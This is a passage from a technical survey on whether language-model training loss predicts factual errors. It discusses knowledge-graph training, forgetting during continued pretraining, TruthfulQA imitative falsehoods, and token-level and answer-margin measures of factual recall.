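*Hallucination Detox* (2024) claims more broadly that the hallucination scores of Pythia models rise and fall until the end of training, so a settled loss does not guarantee fewer hallucinations. Its scores are poor measures of factual error, because one is perplexity itself and another measures whether a model's answers agree with each other, which false answers can also do. Its more relevant finding is that in question answering, the models' answers matched the correct ones best at earlier checkpoints.

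Models can also begin to make confident errors as they learn facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of made-up people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other details. The models first learned how common each answer was overall. Their loss on the details then stopped falling for a while before they learned which details belonged to which person. As soon as they learned this, they also began to give confident false answers about people who had not appeared in training.

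The training loss could not penalize false confidence about unfamiliar people, because every biography described someone from the same fixed group. Real text keeps introducing new people, so a model that was too confident about them would have a higher loss. The experiment may therefore overstate how much false confidence ordinary pretraining produces.

### Training on a known set of facts

When a model trained on web text makes an error, researchers usually can't tell whether the right answer was in its training data. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, avoided this problem by training models only on facts from a Google database. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. The models were given the subject and relation and had to supply the object. An answer counted as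 a hallucination if it matched no object listed for that subject and relation in the data.

The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters. Most comparisons used datasets of about 6.5 million and 65 million facts, and training runs of up to 200 passes through the data. On each dataset, larger models and longer training generally reduced both the loss and the rate of false answers about facts in the data. The loss covered all tokens in the training facts, not only the objects.

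The larger dataset raised both the loss and the error rate for a given model size and number of passes. In ordinary text, more data usually lowers the loss because documents share vocabulary, grammar and many facts. Here each fact appeared once per pass and most could not be inferred from the others, so a larger dataset mainly meant more to memorize. A model with a higher error rate can still get more facts right in total. With 5% errors on 6.5 million facts, a model gets about 6.2 million right, while one with 50% errors on 65 million gets more than 32 million right.

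Loss and errors diverged in three ways. First, no model got more than half of the facts missing from the training data right. After about 20 passes, further training increased errors on these facts while errors on the training facts kept falling. Training loss does not reflect this increase because it is measured only on facts the model has seen.

On the smaller dataset, the error rates of models with 113 million and 404 million parameters on their training facts rose at some training lengths, with no matching rise in training loss. This rise is unexplained, but one possible reason is that objects make up only part of each fact. About 20 facts fit into 256 tokens, or roughly 13 tokens per fact. If the probability of the right object fell from 95% to 70% and nothing else changed, the error rate would rise from 5% to 30%, but the average loss would rise by only about 0.02 nats per token. Hron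 and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A model's rate of false answers can change without any change to the model or its loss. The largest and longest-trained model gave false answers to about 5% of questions about the smaller dataset when it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities, and to about 1.5% when it always chose the most likely token. The loss was identical in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities. However, a model that always chooses the most likely token will name the same song every time it is asked for one on a given album.

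Even the 5% rate required a model about ten times larger than the size usually considered optimal for a given amount of computing power. Hron and colleagues add that such models' errors are harder to detect, as measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. This score depends on how common errors are, although they state that it does not. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when half of the answers are false and about 0.05 when one in twenty is. Some of the apparent difficulty therefore comes from the models making fewer errors.

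### Learning new documents and forgetting old facts

Developers use continued pretraining to update a finished model with new documents, and often judge progress by the loss on those documents. Jiang and colleagues tested how well this works with Meta's Llama 2. They trained it on the opening sections of 256 Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, then asked it questions about them and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

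| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the articles | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| After training on the articles | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| After practice on other articles and questions, then training on the articles | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Without training, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

In separate runs of the smaller model with different numbers of passes, accuracy rose as perplexity on the articles approached 1, so lower loss on these documents went with better recall of their contents. But accuracy still differed among runs that had all reached a perplexity of 1, and was usually higher after more passes or with a higher learning rate, up to a point. Perplexity therefore can't be used to tell which run has learned more once the models can recite the documents.

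Accuracy was only 27.6% even at a perplexity of about 1, which Jiang and colleagues call the "perplexity curse". The third row of the table suggests why. Before training on the test articles, the models in that row had trained on other film articles and questions about them. This practice could not have taught them the new facts, but it apparently helped them store facts in a form they could retrieve when questioned.

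Meanwhile, accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of older questions mostly about Wikipedia articles, fell. Perplexity on the new film articles cannot reflect this drop because those articles don't contain the older facts.

Zucchet and colleagues saw the same kind of forgetting in their small models. When they continued training on a new group of made-up people, the models lost much of what they knew about the original group within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new one. Mixing in some of the original biographies helped only partly. The researchers measured loss on the details of both groups, and it rose sharply for the original group as the models forgot them, so loss reflected the forgetting when it was measured on the facts at risk.

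### Recall that falls while perplexity improves

Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, argue that loss is a poor guide even to the facts in the new documents. They chose 50 people and 50 places, half of them mentioned very often in a large training collection and half less often. They trained three chat models on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages that were about these people and places or mentioned them. After each pass through the pages, or epoch, the models answered ten questions about each person or place.

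The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. They scored answers by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the correct answer that appear in the model's reply. This measure is more lenient than exact matching and does not directly count false statements. If the correct answer is "John Williams", the reply "Robbie Williams" scores 50%, and a reply that names both men scores 100%.

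The table shows the runs with ordinary LoRA.

| Epoch | OLMo 7B: perplexity | OLMo 7B: recall | Llama 1B: perplexity | Llama 1B: recall | Llama 8B: perplexity | Llama 8B: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not given | 41% | Not given | 30% | Not given | 52% |
| 2 | 8.28 | 45% | 11.66 | 35% | 7.16 | 52% |
| 4 | 8.05 | 41% | 11.06 | 40% | 6.54 | 48% |
| 6 | 7.89 | 39% | 10.73 | 40% | 6.12 | 51% |
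| 8 | 7.76 | 38% | 10.49 | 40% | 5.80 | 51% |
| 10 | 7.65 | 35% | 10.30 | 40% | 5.56 | 51% |

Perplexity fell steadily in all three models, but recall changed differently in each. In OLMo, recall rose briefly and then dropped below its starting point. In Llama 1B, it rose and stayed up, which does not fit the claim that gains are generally short-lived. In the larger Llama model, it hardly changed. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest perplexity would have given the worst recall of the listed OLMo checkpoints, but one of the best results for Llama 1B.

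Mousavi and colleagues also report that models learned little about less frequently mentioned people and places. This finding depends on their rule that a model has "acquired" a subject only if it averages at least 60% on the ten questions. Less common subjects started with lower scores, so fewer could reach the threshold. In the small Llama model, average recall rose by about the same amount for both groups, from 38% to 48% for common subjects and from 22% to 31% for less common ones.

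In a longer experiment, the small Llama model was trained for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages. Recall peaked at 37% to 38% in epochs 3 to 5, then fell to between 20% and 23%, below the 30% measured before training. Perplexity fell quickly and then leveled off.

### Whether overfitting explains the decline

How to interpret these results depends on which text was used to measure perplexity, which Mousavi and colleagues do not specify. They probably used the training documents. Some of their models trained on a version of the pages with a tag before and after each name, and these models had a much lower perplexity, 4.74 compared with 8.28 for OLMo after two epochs. The easily predicted tags would lower the average if each model was measured on its own training text, but training on tags would be unlikely to have such a large effect if every model was measured on the same untagged text.

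If this is right, overfitting is the most likely explanation for much of the collapse in the 100-epoch run, since the model trained on the same 100 pages 100 times. Mousavi and colleagues argue that the run rules out too little exposure to the facts as the cause, but it does not rule out too much. Measuring perplexity on new sentences that state the same facts would have been a better test. If perplexity had risen as recall fell, loss on such text would have predicted the decline.

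The models may also have become worse at answering questions of any kind. In the 100-epoch run, average accuracy on two unrelated multiple-choice tests fell from 50% to below 30% within ten epochs, and random guessing would score about 29%. The chat models were trained on plain documents without the usual conversation format. Jiang and colleagues noticed that their models stopped following the question format after several passes over plain documents, so they mixed in 64 questions with answers. Mousavi and colleagues don't report doing this. Some facts that seem forgotten may therefore still have been in the model.

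The ten-epoch runs are harder to attribute to memorization of the pages. If the perplexities in the table come from the training documents, OLMo was still far from being able to recite those documents when its recall declined. Its loss fell by only 0.08 nats per token between epochs 2 and 10. The LoRA setup changed only part of the attention step, while Zucchet and colleagues and earlier work locate stored facts mainly in the feed-forward networks. Because the training left those networks unchanged, it may have adjusted the models to the style of the pages without storing many new facts.

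Ordinary pretraining gives little reason to expect the same collapse. It usually uses each document once or a few times, mixed with a wide variety of other text, and updates all of the model's parameters. Recall generally increased during the OLMo and Pythia pretraining runs.

Continued pretraining does not have to erase older facts. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters on 6 billion or 40 billion tokens of educational web pages collected after the models' original training data. They tested the models with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions based on daily news. Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their original cutoff date, and five improved on questions about earlier events. LoRA worked as well as training all the parameters if it added enough parameters,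 so LoRA alone does not explain the forgetting in the Wikipedia experiments.

The most likely reason for the difference is the variety of the text. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in the new collections had not appeared in an earlier one. Many of the other pages probably repeated older information and so helped the models retain it. The reported gains may be somewhat too high, because Öncel and colleagues tried two to nine learning rates per model and reported the best result.

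Many individual answers also changed in ways these averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%. Not every change from right to wrong is a forgotten fact, because a model that guessed at random before and after training would change its answer in each direction on about 25% of the questions.

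## Tests built on popular misconceptions

Language models learn to predict text that includes people's mistakes. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same false belief, a model with a lower loss should give that belief a higher probability. This is the one case where a better fit to the text is a reason to expect more falsehoods. The main evidence is TruthfulQA, on which larger models did worse in 2021. Many larger and newer models don't follow this pattern, and part of the original decline arose because small models scored well by giving true but uninformative answers.

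### Why a better fit could produce more falsehoods

Suppose that 60% of the answers people write to a question about cracking your knuckles say it causes arthritis, 30% correctly say that nothing happens, and 10% are irrelevant. A weak model gives these three answers probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, for an expected loss of 1.32 nats. A model that matches the text exactly has the lowest possible loss, 0.90 nats, but it gives the myth a probability of 60%. Its answer margin is −0.69, compared with zero for the weak model. It repeats the myth every time if it always writes its most likely answer. If it samples answers at random, it repeats the myth as often as people do, as the bound on false output implies for any perfect model.

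Lin and colleagues distinguish these imitative falsehoods from errors a model makes because it has learned its training text poorly. For example, GPT-3 answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Nothing in human writing makes that wrong number likely, so a model that fits the text better should not make the error. Lin and colleagues therefore predicted that larger models, which have lower loss, would make fewer errors of this kind but more imitative falsehoods. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to any task in which a wrong answer is more probable as text than the right one.

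The prediction is less certain if a model can distinguish between kinds of text. Suppose three quarters of the answers about knuckles come from forum posts, where 75% repeat the myth, and the rest come from medical articles, where 15% do. The overall share is still 60%. A model that distinguishes the two sources has a lower loss than one that does not, and it assigns the myth a probability of only 15% when the text reads like a medical article.

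Models appear to use the accuracy of earlier text to predict what comes next. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Llama 3 8B completed sentences about which language a person speaks, and it gave the correct answer a lower probability when false sentences came first. A simple classifier using only the model's internal activity could also separate true sentences from false ones with over 95% accuracy. Better prediction could therefore make a model more truthful after accurate text but less truthful after inaccurate text.

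### How TruthfulQA selects questions and scores answers

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They began with questions that some people would answer falsely, tried them on the largest GPT-3 model, and discarded those it consistently got right. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 "unfiltered" questions without testing them on the model.

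In the main test, a model answers in a sentence, always choosing the most likely next token. The default prompt contains six trivia questions with answers. One asks for the square root of banana, and its answer is "I have no comment." The researchers judged whether each answer was truthful and whether it was informative, without knowing which model had written it. They used model size as a stand-in for loss rather than comparing loss with truthfulness directly.

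One person with internet access answered 94% of a sample of 250 questions truthfully. The best model scored 58%. Larger models usually did worse than smaller ones in the same family. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Truthful but uninformative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
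| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% | 22% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% | 20% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% | 19% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% | 33.3% | 19% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% | 8.6% | 20% |

Truthfulness declines from the smallest to the largest model in each family entirely because the largest gives fewer uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model replied, "You smash a mirror", which counts as true but is uninformative. The largest predicted seven years of bad luck. At every size, about one in five informative answers was true, so factual precision hardly changed. But the largest GPT-3 model gave a false, informative answer to 79% of the questions, compared with 59% for the smallest.

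The prompt affected truthfulness even more than model size did. GPT-3 175B was truthful on 12.5% of the questions when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, and on 58.1% when the prompt told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain. Both results came from the same model, with the same loss on any fixed text. Only 21.4% of its answers under the second prompt were both true and informative, little better than the 18.2% under the default prompt.

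*No One Size Fits All* (2026) describes two scores that researchers use for a multiple-choice version of the test. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single true option gets the highest probability. MC2 is the share of probability that goes to true answers when a question has several true and several false ones. Lin and colleagues used MC2 and found that GPT-J scored 12% lower than the smallest GPT-Neo model and that most models were below chance. This is better evidence of imitation than the decline in written answers, because a model cannot raise its multiple-choice score by giving uninformative replies.

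### Whether the questions were unfair to GPT-3

Choosing questions that GPT-3 gets wrong could produce a low score even if the model isn't imitating misconceptions, for example if odd phrasing confuses it. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question so that it no longer involved a misconception. GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies originated in China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies originated in the United States. Larger models in every family did better on these control questions. Rewording the original questions made little difference, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-J models still did worse than smaller ones.

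GPT-Neo and GPT-J also showed the decline, although nobody had filtered the questions against them. But they were trained on text similar to GPT-3's, so they could share some of its other weaknesses. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are better at ruling out problems with wording than problems with meaning.

The separate scores for unfiltered questions help show how much the filtering mattered. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit. From the smallest to the largest GPT-3 model, the average fell from 0.330 to 0.209 on all questions and from 0.378 to 0.284 on unfiltered ones, so filtering accounts for roughly a fifth of the decline. It also accounts for the drop between the two largest models. On unfiltered questions, the 175-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the 6.7-billion-parameter one (0.284 compared with 0.258), although this difference could be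 chance.

This estimate probably understates the effect of selection, because the researchers wrote the unfiltered questions after practicing on GPT-3. But GPT-J also scored about 0.10 lower than the smallest GPT-Neo model on the unfiltered questions, so filtering cannot explain the whole trend.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

The strongest early counterexample came from two DeepMind models, Gopher and Chinchilla. Gopher has 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla, released in 2022, has 70 billion, but DeepMind trained it on more than four times as much text using the same amount of computing power. Chinchilla had the lower loss on every part of the Pile, a varied text collection. On WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 7.16 compared with Gopher's 7.75, which means its loss was 0.08 nats lower.

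| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MC1 with no examples | 29.5% | 43.6% |
| MC1 with ten examples | 43.7% | 66.7% |

Random guessing would score 22.6% on TruthfulQA. DeepMind's researchers concluded that better modeling of the training data can, by itself, greatly improve scores on the test. This contradicts the idea that a lower loss must make a model less truthful.

DeepMind used a different format from Lin and colleagues, which could have affected the result. Its prompt introduced "a highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI" and listed all the options, and the model had to choose a letter. The original format scores each answer separately by its probability, which depends partly on the answer's wording. A model may be able to recognize the true statement in a list even if it would write the myth when answering freely.

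DeepMind's tests of three Gopher-family models show that the format did not create the upward trend with size.

| Format | 1.4 billion parameters | 7.1 billion | 280 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, options not listed | 22.5% | 25.3% | 27.3% |
| DeepMind prompt, options not listed | 20.4% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| DeepMind prompt, options listed | 21.7% | 23.0% | 29.5% |
| DeepMind prompt, options listed, ten examples | 22.0% | 22.9% | 43.7% |

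Scores rose with size in every format. Without examples, the increases are small relative to each score's standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, but the scores show no sign of a decline. The effect of the ten examples is more of a problem for DeepMind's conclusion. They raised Gopher's score by 14.2 points without changing the model, as much as Chinchilla's lead over Gopher with no examples. Chinchilla might therefore have gained partly by being better at multiple-choice tests. But its lead grew to 23 points when both models had ten examples, so unfamiliarity with the format is unlikely to explain the whole lead. However, the examples came from TruthfulQA itself and could have taught the models to reject the obvious answer. Lin and colleagues had warned against using the test with examples for this reason.

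Leaked questions are an unlikely explanation because DeepMind assembled the training data before TruthfulQA came out. The data may have included pages that correct popular myths, such as Wikipedia's list of common misconceptions, which Lin and colleagues used as a source. Learning from such pages would genuinely improve a model's knowledge.

The comparison still cannot show that the lower loss caused the higher score, because Chinchilla also differed from Gopher in size, amount of training text, tokenizer and training algorithm. "Better modeling alone" is too strong a conclusion from one pair of models. However, a separate set of misconceptions in BIG-bench supports the upward trend. With five examples in the prompt, accuracy in the Gopher family was about 50% at 1.4 billion parameters, 54% at 7.1 billion and 62% at 280 billion.

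### Amber's decline during pretraining

In *LLM360*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) tested 360 checkpoints from a single training run of Amber, a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its 1.26 trillion training tokens came mostly from web pages, with about 23% from code and 2% from Wikipedia. Amber's ARC and HellaSwag scores rose throughout training, its MMLU score fell and then rose, and its TruthfulQA score appeared to fall. Other checkpoint studies found that factual recall usually improves during pretraining, so Amber may have learned more facts while also giving myths a higher probability.

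The decline may be partly due to the starting score. Liu and colleagues followed the settings of a public leaderboard that used MC2. According to *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), a TruthfulQA question has an average of 3.47 true answers and 4.12 false ones. A model that gave every answer equal probability would score about 46%. Several base models of Amber's size (models trained only to predict the next token) scored between 33% and 39%. If Amber started near an even split, its score would have fallen as it learned which answers people tend to write. The imitation argument predicts this decline, although the length and wording of the answers also affect MC2.

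An experiment in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics* (2024) suggests that the decline affected the finished model even after further training. The researchers calculated how chat training had changed the predictions of a late Amber checkpoint, then applied the same change to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. The adjusted middle checkpoints were more truthful than AmberChat, the actual chat model. The paper also suggests that higher perplexity goes with worse answers to TruthfulQA questions, but its only evidence is a few sample answers.

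Amber's result does not hold for every improved model of this size. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the first LLaMA 7B scored 34.3% on TruthfulQA, while Llama 2 7B, which Meta trained on twice as much text, scored 39.0%. Meta also changed the data, so the amount of text may not explain the higher score.

### Models that switch between plausibility and truth

Amber's overall trend could also hide large changes between nearby checkpoints. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, looked for such changes in OLMo 3 models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and Apertus models with 8 billion and 70 billion. Both families have public training data and checkpoints. They used only the main stage of pretraining, when documents appear in random order, so a planned change in the data could not explain the results.

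Their test separates what sounds true from what is true. The prompt first shows obviously true or false claims, each labeled "True" or "False", such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then judges a claim that sounds false but is true, or the reverse. One set has 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and uses eight labeled claims in each prompt. The other has 277 common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles, and uses 100 labeled claims in each prompt. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the two answers and averaged the results over four random selections of labeled claims.

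In both families, accuracy repeatedly rose and fell during training. One checkpoint could classify the claims correctly, a later one could classify them by how plausible they sounded, and a still later one could be correct again. Wen and colleagues found similar switching in other tests. The most extreme published example comes from an arithmetic test in which the answers in the prompt increase by one each time but the correct next answer breaks the pattern. OLMo 3 32B scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

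Wen and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations:

- Accuracy on ten common datasets, including knowledge questions, stayed stable, so the checkpoints were not generally unreliable.
- The switching remained when they measured the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, so it was not caused by small changes around a cutoff.
- One extra training step barely changed the answers of the OLMo 3 32B checkpoint they tested.
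- Averaging the parameters of five checkpoints reduced the switching in the arithmetic test but did not remove it.

One possible explanation is that simple and more general ways of solving a task compete for a model's limited capacity, and recent training data determines which one the model uses. In a small experiment, selected training documents pushed OLMo 3 32B steadily toward one or the other. But the experiment tested only the arithmetic pattern, so this explanation may not apply to the changes on misconceptions.

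The truth test also has a weakness that these checks do not address, because every surprising truth has the answer "True" and every misconception has the answer "False". A model that became more inclined to answer "True" would improve on the first set and get worse on the second, even if its knowledge had not changed. Comparing the two sets at each checkpoint would help separate this bias from a real change in how the model judges claims.

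Wen and colleagues report that pretraining loss looked stable while models' answers switched, so loss could not be used to tell which checkpoints would favor plausible answers over correct ones. This is a problem for anyone who chooses checkpoints by loss. Larger models resisted misleading patterns more often, but they also switched on harder tasks.

### Newer models and the remaining trend

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026), the broadest comparison of base models, collected TruthfulQA MC1 scores for 63 models from 16 families. In most families, scores fell and then rose as models got larger. The estimated turning points range from 0.12 billion parameters for OPT to 7 billion for Falcon. Microsoft's Phi and Alibaba's Qwen3 models showed no decline at any size tested, which Amin attributes mainly to more carefully selected training data.

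The turning points are much less certain than the general pattern. For the Pythia models, Amin estimates a turning point at 3.5 billion parameters, with a range of 2.9 billion to 13.4 billion. The upper end is larger than the biggest Pythia model. Across all eight Pythia models, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag scores had a correlation of −0.989, so TruthfulQA scores could have recovered only slightly, if at all, within the family. Validation loss fell along a smooth curve, and lower loss went with lower truthfulness scores in these models.

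Recent small models show less of a decline. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose with size in every family tested. Only models with fewer than a billion parameters scored below chance on TruthfulQA. Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, scored 22.4%, while guessing would give about 26%. Training aimed at factuality can still leave a small model near chance. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored about 25% on MC1 after such training.

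Chat models with 65 billion to 72 billion parameters scored between 45% and 64% in a comparison in *LLM360 K2* (2025). Two chat versions of K2 scored 44.7% and 57.3%. These scores are weak evidence about the effect of pretraining loss, because developers train chat models further to give helpful and accurate answers. Lin and colleagues found that further training also changed the results of an early Anthropic model. Its scores rose with size at the top of the range after it was trained to imitate a "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt, but without that training they showed the original decline.

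High scores from recent models also need more caution than Chinchilla's, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021. Later web collections may contain them, and a model could memorize the answers without becoming more truthful about other myths. Some answers are disputed. Lin and colleagues had one person check 100 questions, and that person chose a different answer on 7% of them. After allowing for mistakes by their checkers, they estimate that people would disagree with 2% to 6% of their judgments. That much disagreement is too small to explain the differences between Gopher and Chinchilla, but it is enough to make a gap of one or two points meaningless.

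For base models, the original trend holds mainly at small sizes and in models trained on ordinary web text, such as Pythia and Amber. Question selection explains a modest part of GPT-3's decline, and uninformative answers explain the fall in its truthfulness rate but not its below-chance multiple-choice scores. The later recovery in larger models shows that imitation does not make falsehoods rise indefinitely as loss falls. None of these studies counted how often the training text repeated or corrected each myth. With such counts, researchers could test whether falling loss makes a myth more probable only when text resembling the prompt repeats the myth more often than it corrects it.

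## Loss on the words that state facts

Most words in a text do not state facts, so changes in how well a model predicts names and dates may barely change its average loss. Measuring loss only on the words that answer a factual question avoids this problem but does not reliably improve predictions of factual errors, because whether a model answers correctly also depends on the probability it assigns to wrong answers. Measures that use more information about individual tokens have predicted scores on knowledge tests much better, although researchers first had to fit them to other test results.

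### How to compute answer loss

To compute answer loss, one gives the model a question $q$ followed by its correct answer and counts only the answer's tokens, $a_1$ to $a_m$:

$$L_{\text{answer}}=-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ln p(a_j\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{j-1})$$

The model does not have to write anything. Researchers often divide the sum by the answer's length so that long answers do not look worse just because they are long. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) divides by the number of bytes in the correct option of a multiple-choice question. It counts the model's answer as correct if the correct option has the highest probability after a similar adjustment for length in characters.

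This adjustment can change which answer counts as the model's choice. Suppose a tokenizer splits "Antwerp" into two tokens, which the model gives probabilities of 0.20 and 0.90, while "Ghent" is one token with a probability of 0.25. The model is more likely to write Ghent (25%) than Antwerp (18%). But the loss per character is lower for Antwerp (0.245 nats) than for Ghent (0.277), so the adjusted test counts Antwerp as the model's choice.

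Without the adjustment, answer loss has a simple meaning. For one question, $e^{-L_{\text{answer}}}$ is the probability that the model gives exactly that answer if it draws its tokens at random. For a set of questions, the average answer loss $\bar{L}$ gives only a minimum:

$$\text{expected share correct}\ge e^{-\bar{L}}$$

An average answer loss of 1.5 nats guarantees that at least 22% of randomly drawn answers are correct, but the actual share may be much higher. For example, a model that gives 0.50 to the right answer on each of two questions has an average loss of 0.69 nats and is right 50% of the time. A model that gives 0.99 on one and 0.05 on the other has an average loss of 1.50 nats but is right 52% of the time.

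### Sudden learning behind a smooth average

Average loss also hides which facts a model has learned. For example, a model's loss on each of 1,000 factual tokens might drop suddenly from 5 nats to 0.5 when it learns that token. If the model learns ten of them every thousand training steps, the average falls steadily by 0.045 nats per thousand steps, although the loss on no single token falls gradually.

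Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found a similar pattern in real text. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, mathematics and code, and recorded its loss on individual validation tokens at many checkpoints. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to each token *i*:

$$\ell_i(t)\approx \ell_i^{\text{after}}+\Delta_i\bigl[1-\sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\bigr]$$

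Here $t$ is the training step, $\tau_i$ is the midpoint of the drop, $\Delta_i$ is its size and $\lambda_i$ is its steepness. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, as in the formula for invented references. Averaging these curves closely reproduced the model's overall loss curve, which was smooth mainly because the midpoints were spread out, with many tokens learned early and progressively fewer later. The same description held when model size and the amount of training text varied, across more than 110 runs with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

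The models learned rare tokens later than common ones. They learned tokens from books, papers and general web pages early, then those from knowledge-oriented text and mathematics, and finally those from question answering, reasoning and code. Small improvements in loss late in training may therefore include better predictions of many rare names. But Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by frequency and type of document, not by whether they state facts.

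The median drop was 0.82 nats, which makes a token about 2.3 times as likely. That may not be enough to make a true answer the most likely one. In English knowledge-oriented text, the drops were slightly smaller and less steep than average.

Wang and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, in which a small transformer learned to solve arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths. It learned the short ones first. When all lengths were equally common in training, its loss fell in a nearly straight line, whereas loss on real text falls more and more slowly. This supports the idea that the mix of easy and hard tokens shapes the loss curve, but it gives no direct evidence about memorized facts because the task requires calculation.

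In another experiment, the researchers favored training documents whose tokens the model was about to learn, and validation loss fell 11% faster. Two runs could therefore reach the same loss after learning different tokens, and perhaps different facts, though the experiment did not test factual recall.

### Rival answers and the answer margin

Even on a single question, answer loss can improve while the model's answers get worse. The table shows a made-up example.

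| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the likeliest false answer | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Probability of all other replies | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Answer loss (nats) | 2.30 | 1.61 |
| Answer margin (nats) | −0.41 | −0.81 |

Answer loss falls by 0.69 nats because the true answer is now twice as likely. But the likeliest false answer is three times as likely as before and still ranks first. A model that always gives its most likely answer would be wrong at both checkpoints. The answer margin takes this rival into account:

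$$\text{answer margin}=\ln p(\text{true answer})-\ln p(\text{likeliest false answer})$$

The measure is positive when the true answer ranks above every false one. FACTOR uses nearly the same idea when it compares true sentences with altered ones. The OPT checkpoints show why the measure is needed, since right and wrong options both became more likely for most of training.

The later checkpoint may make more or fewer false statements when it samples its answers, depending on the other replies. If they are all false, the chance of a false statement falls from 90% to 80%. If they are all refusals, it rises from 15% to 45%. Neither answer loss nor the answer margin can distinguish these cases.

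The margin can also improve for a long time without changing the answer, for example by rising from −2.0 to −0.1. Su and colleagues found a sign of this on MMLU. The year-to-year variation that predicted how fast the correct answer gained on its strongest rival was essentially unrelated to whether the model ultimately chose it.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much predictability is lost between answer loss and accuracy. They used five families of models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Their calculation starts from the probability of the correct option among everything the model could write, then rescales it so that the probabilities of the listed options sum to 1:

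$$p_{\text{options}}(\text{correct})=\frac{p(\text{correct})}{\sum_{i}p(\text{option}_i)}$$

The model gets the question right if the correct option has the largest share. For each question, the researchers correlated each of these scores with the computing power used to train the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, answer loss had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After rescaling, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the correlations for accuracy were lower still.

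Part of the last decline is unavoidable, because accuracy on one question can only be 0 or 1. Even if every model above a certain amount of computing power got the question right and every model below it got it wrong, the rank correlation would be at most about 0.87. The fall from 90% to 40% is better evidence, because the two scores it compares are both continuous and differ only because of the probabilities of the wrong options.

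Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a four-option question on which the correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model answers correctly if the other three options have 0.2 each and incorrectly if one of them has 0.6, but answer loss is 0.92 nats in both cases. In real models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect options tended to rise together, but the probabilities of incorrect options could differ by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct one.

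These differences do not cancel out over many questions, because a shift from one wrong option to another matters only if one of them is close to the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question separately, but leave open whether such forecasts would be accurate.

### Learning which tokens matter

Instead of choosing the factual tokens by hand, one can let a program find the tokens whose loss best predicts a test score. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, did this with more than 50 open models. They collected 550 short texts, mostly from the benchmarks they wanted to predict, and trained a small scoring model to give each token a weight $w_i$. The weighted loss $C$ then predicts accuracy:

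$$C=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),\qquad \text{accuracy}=\gamma+(1-\gamma)\,\sigma\bigl(\alpha(C-\beta)\bigr)$$

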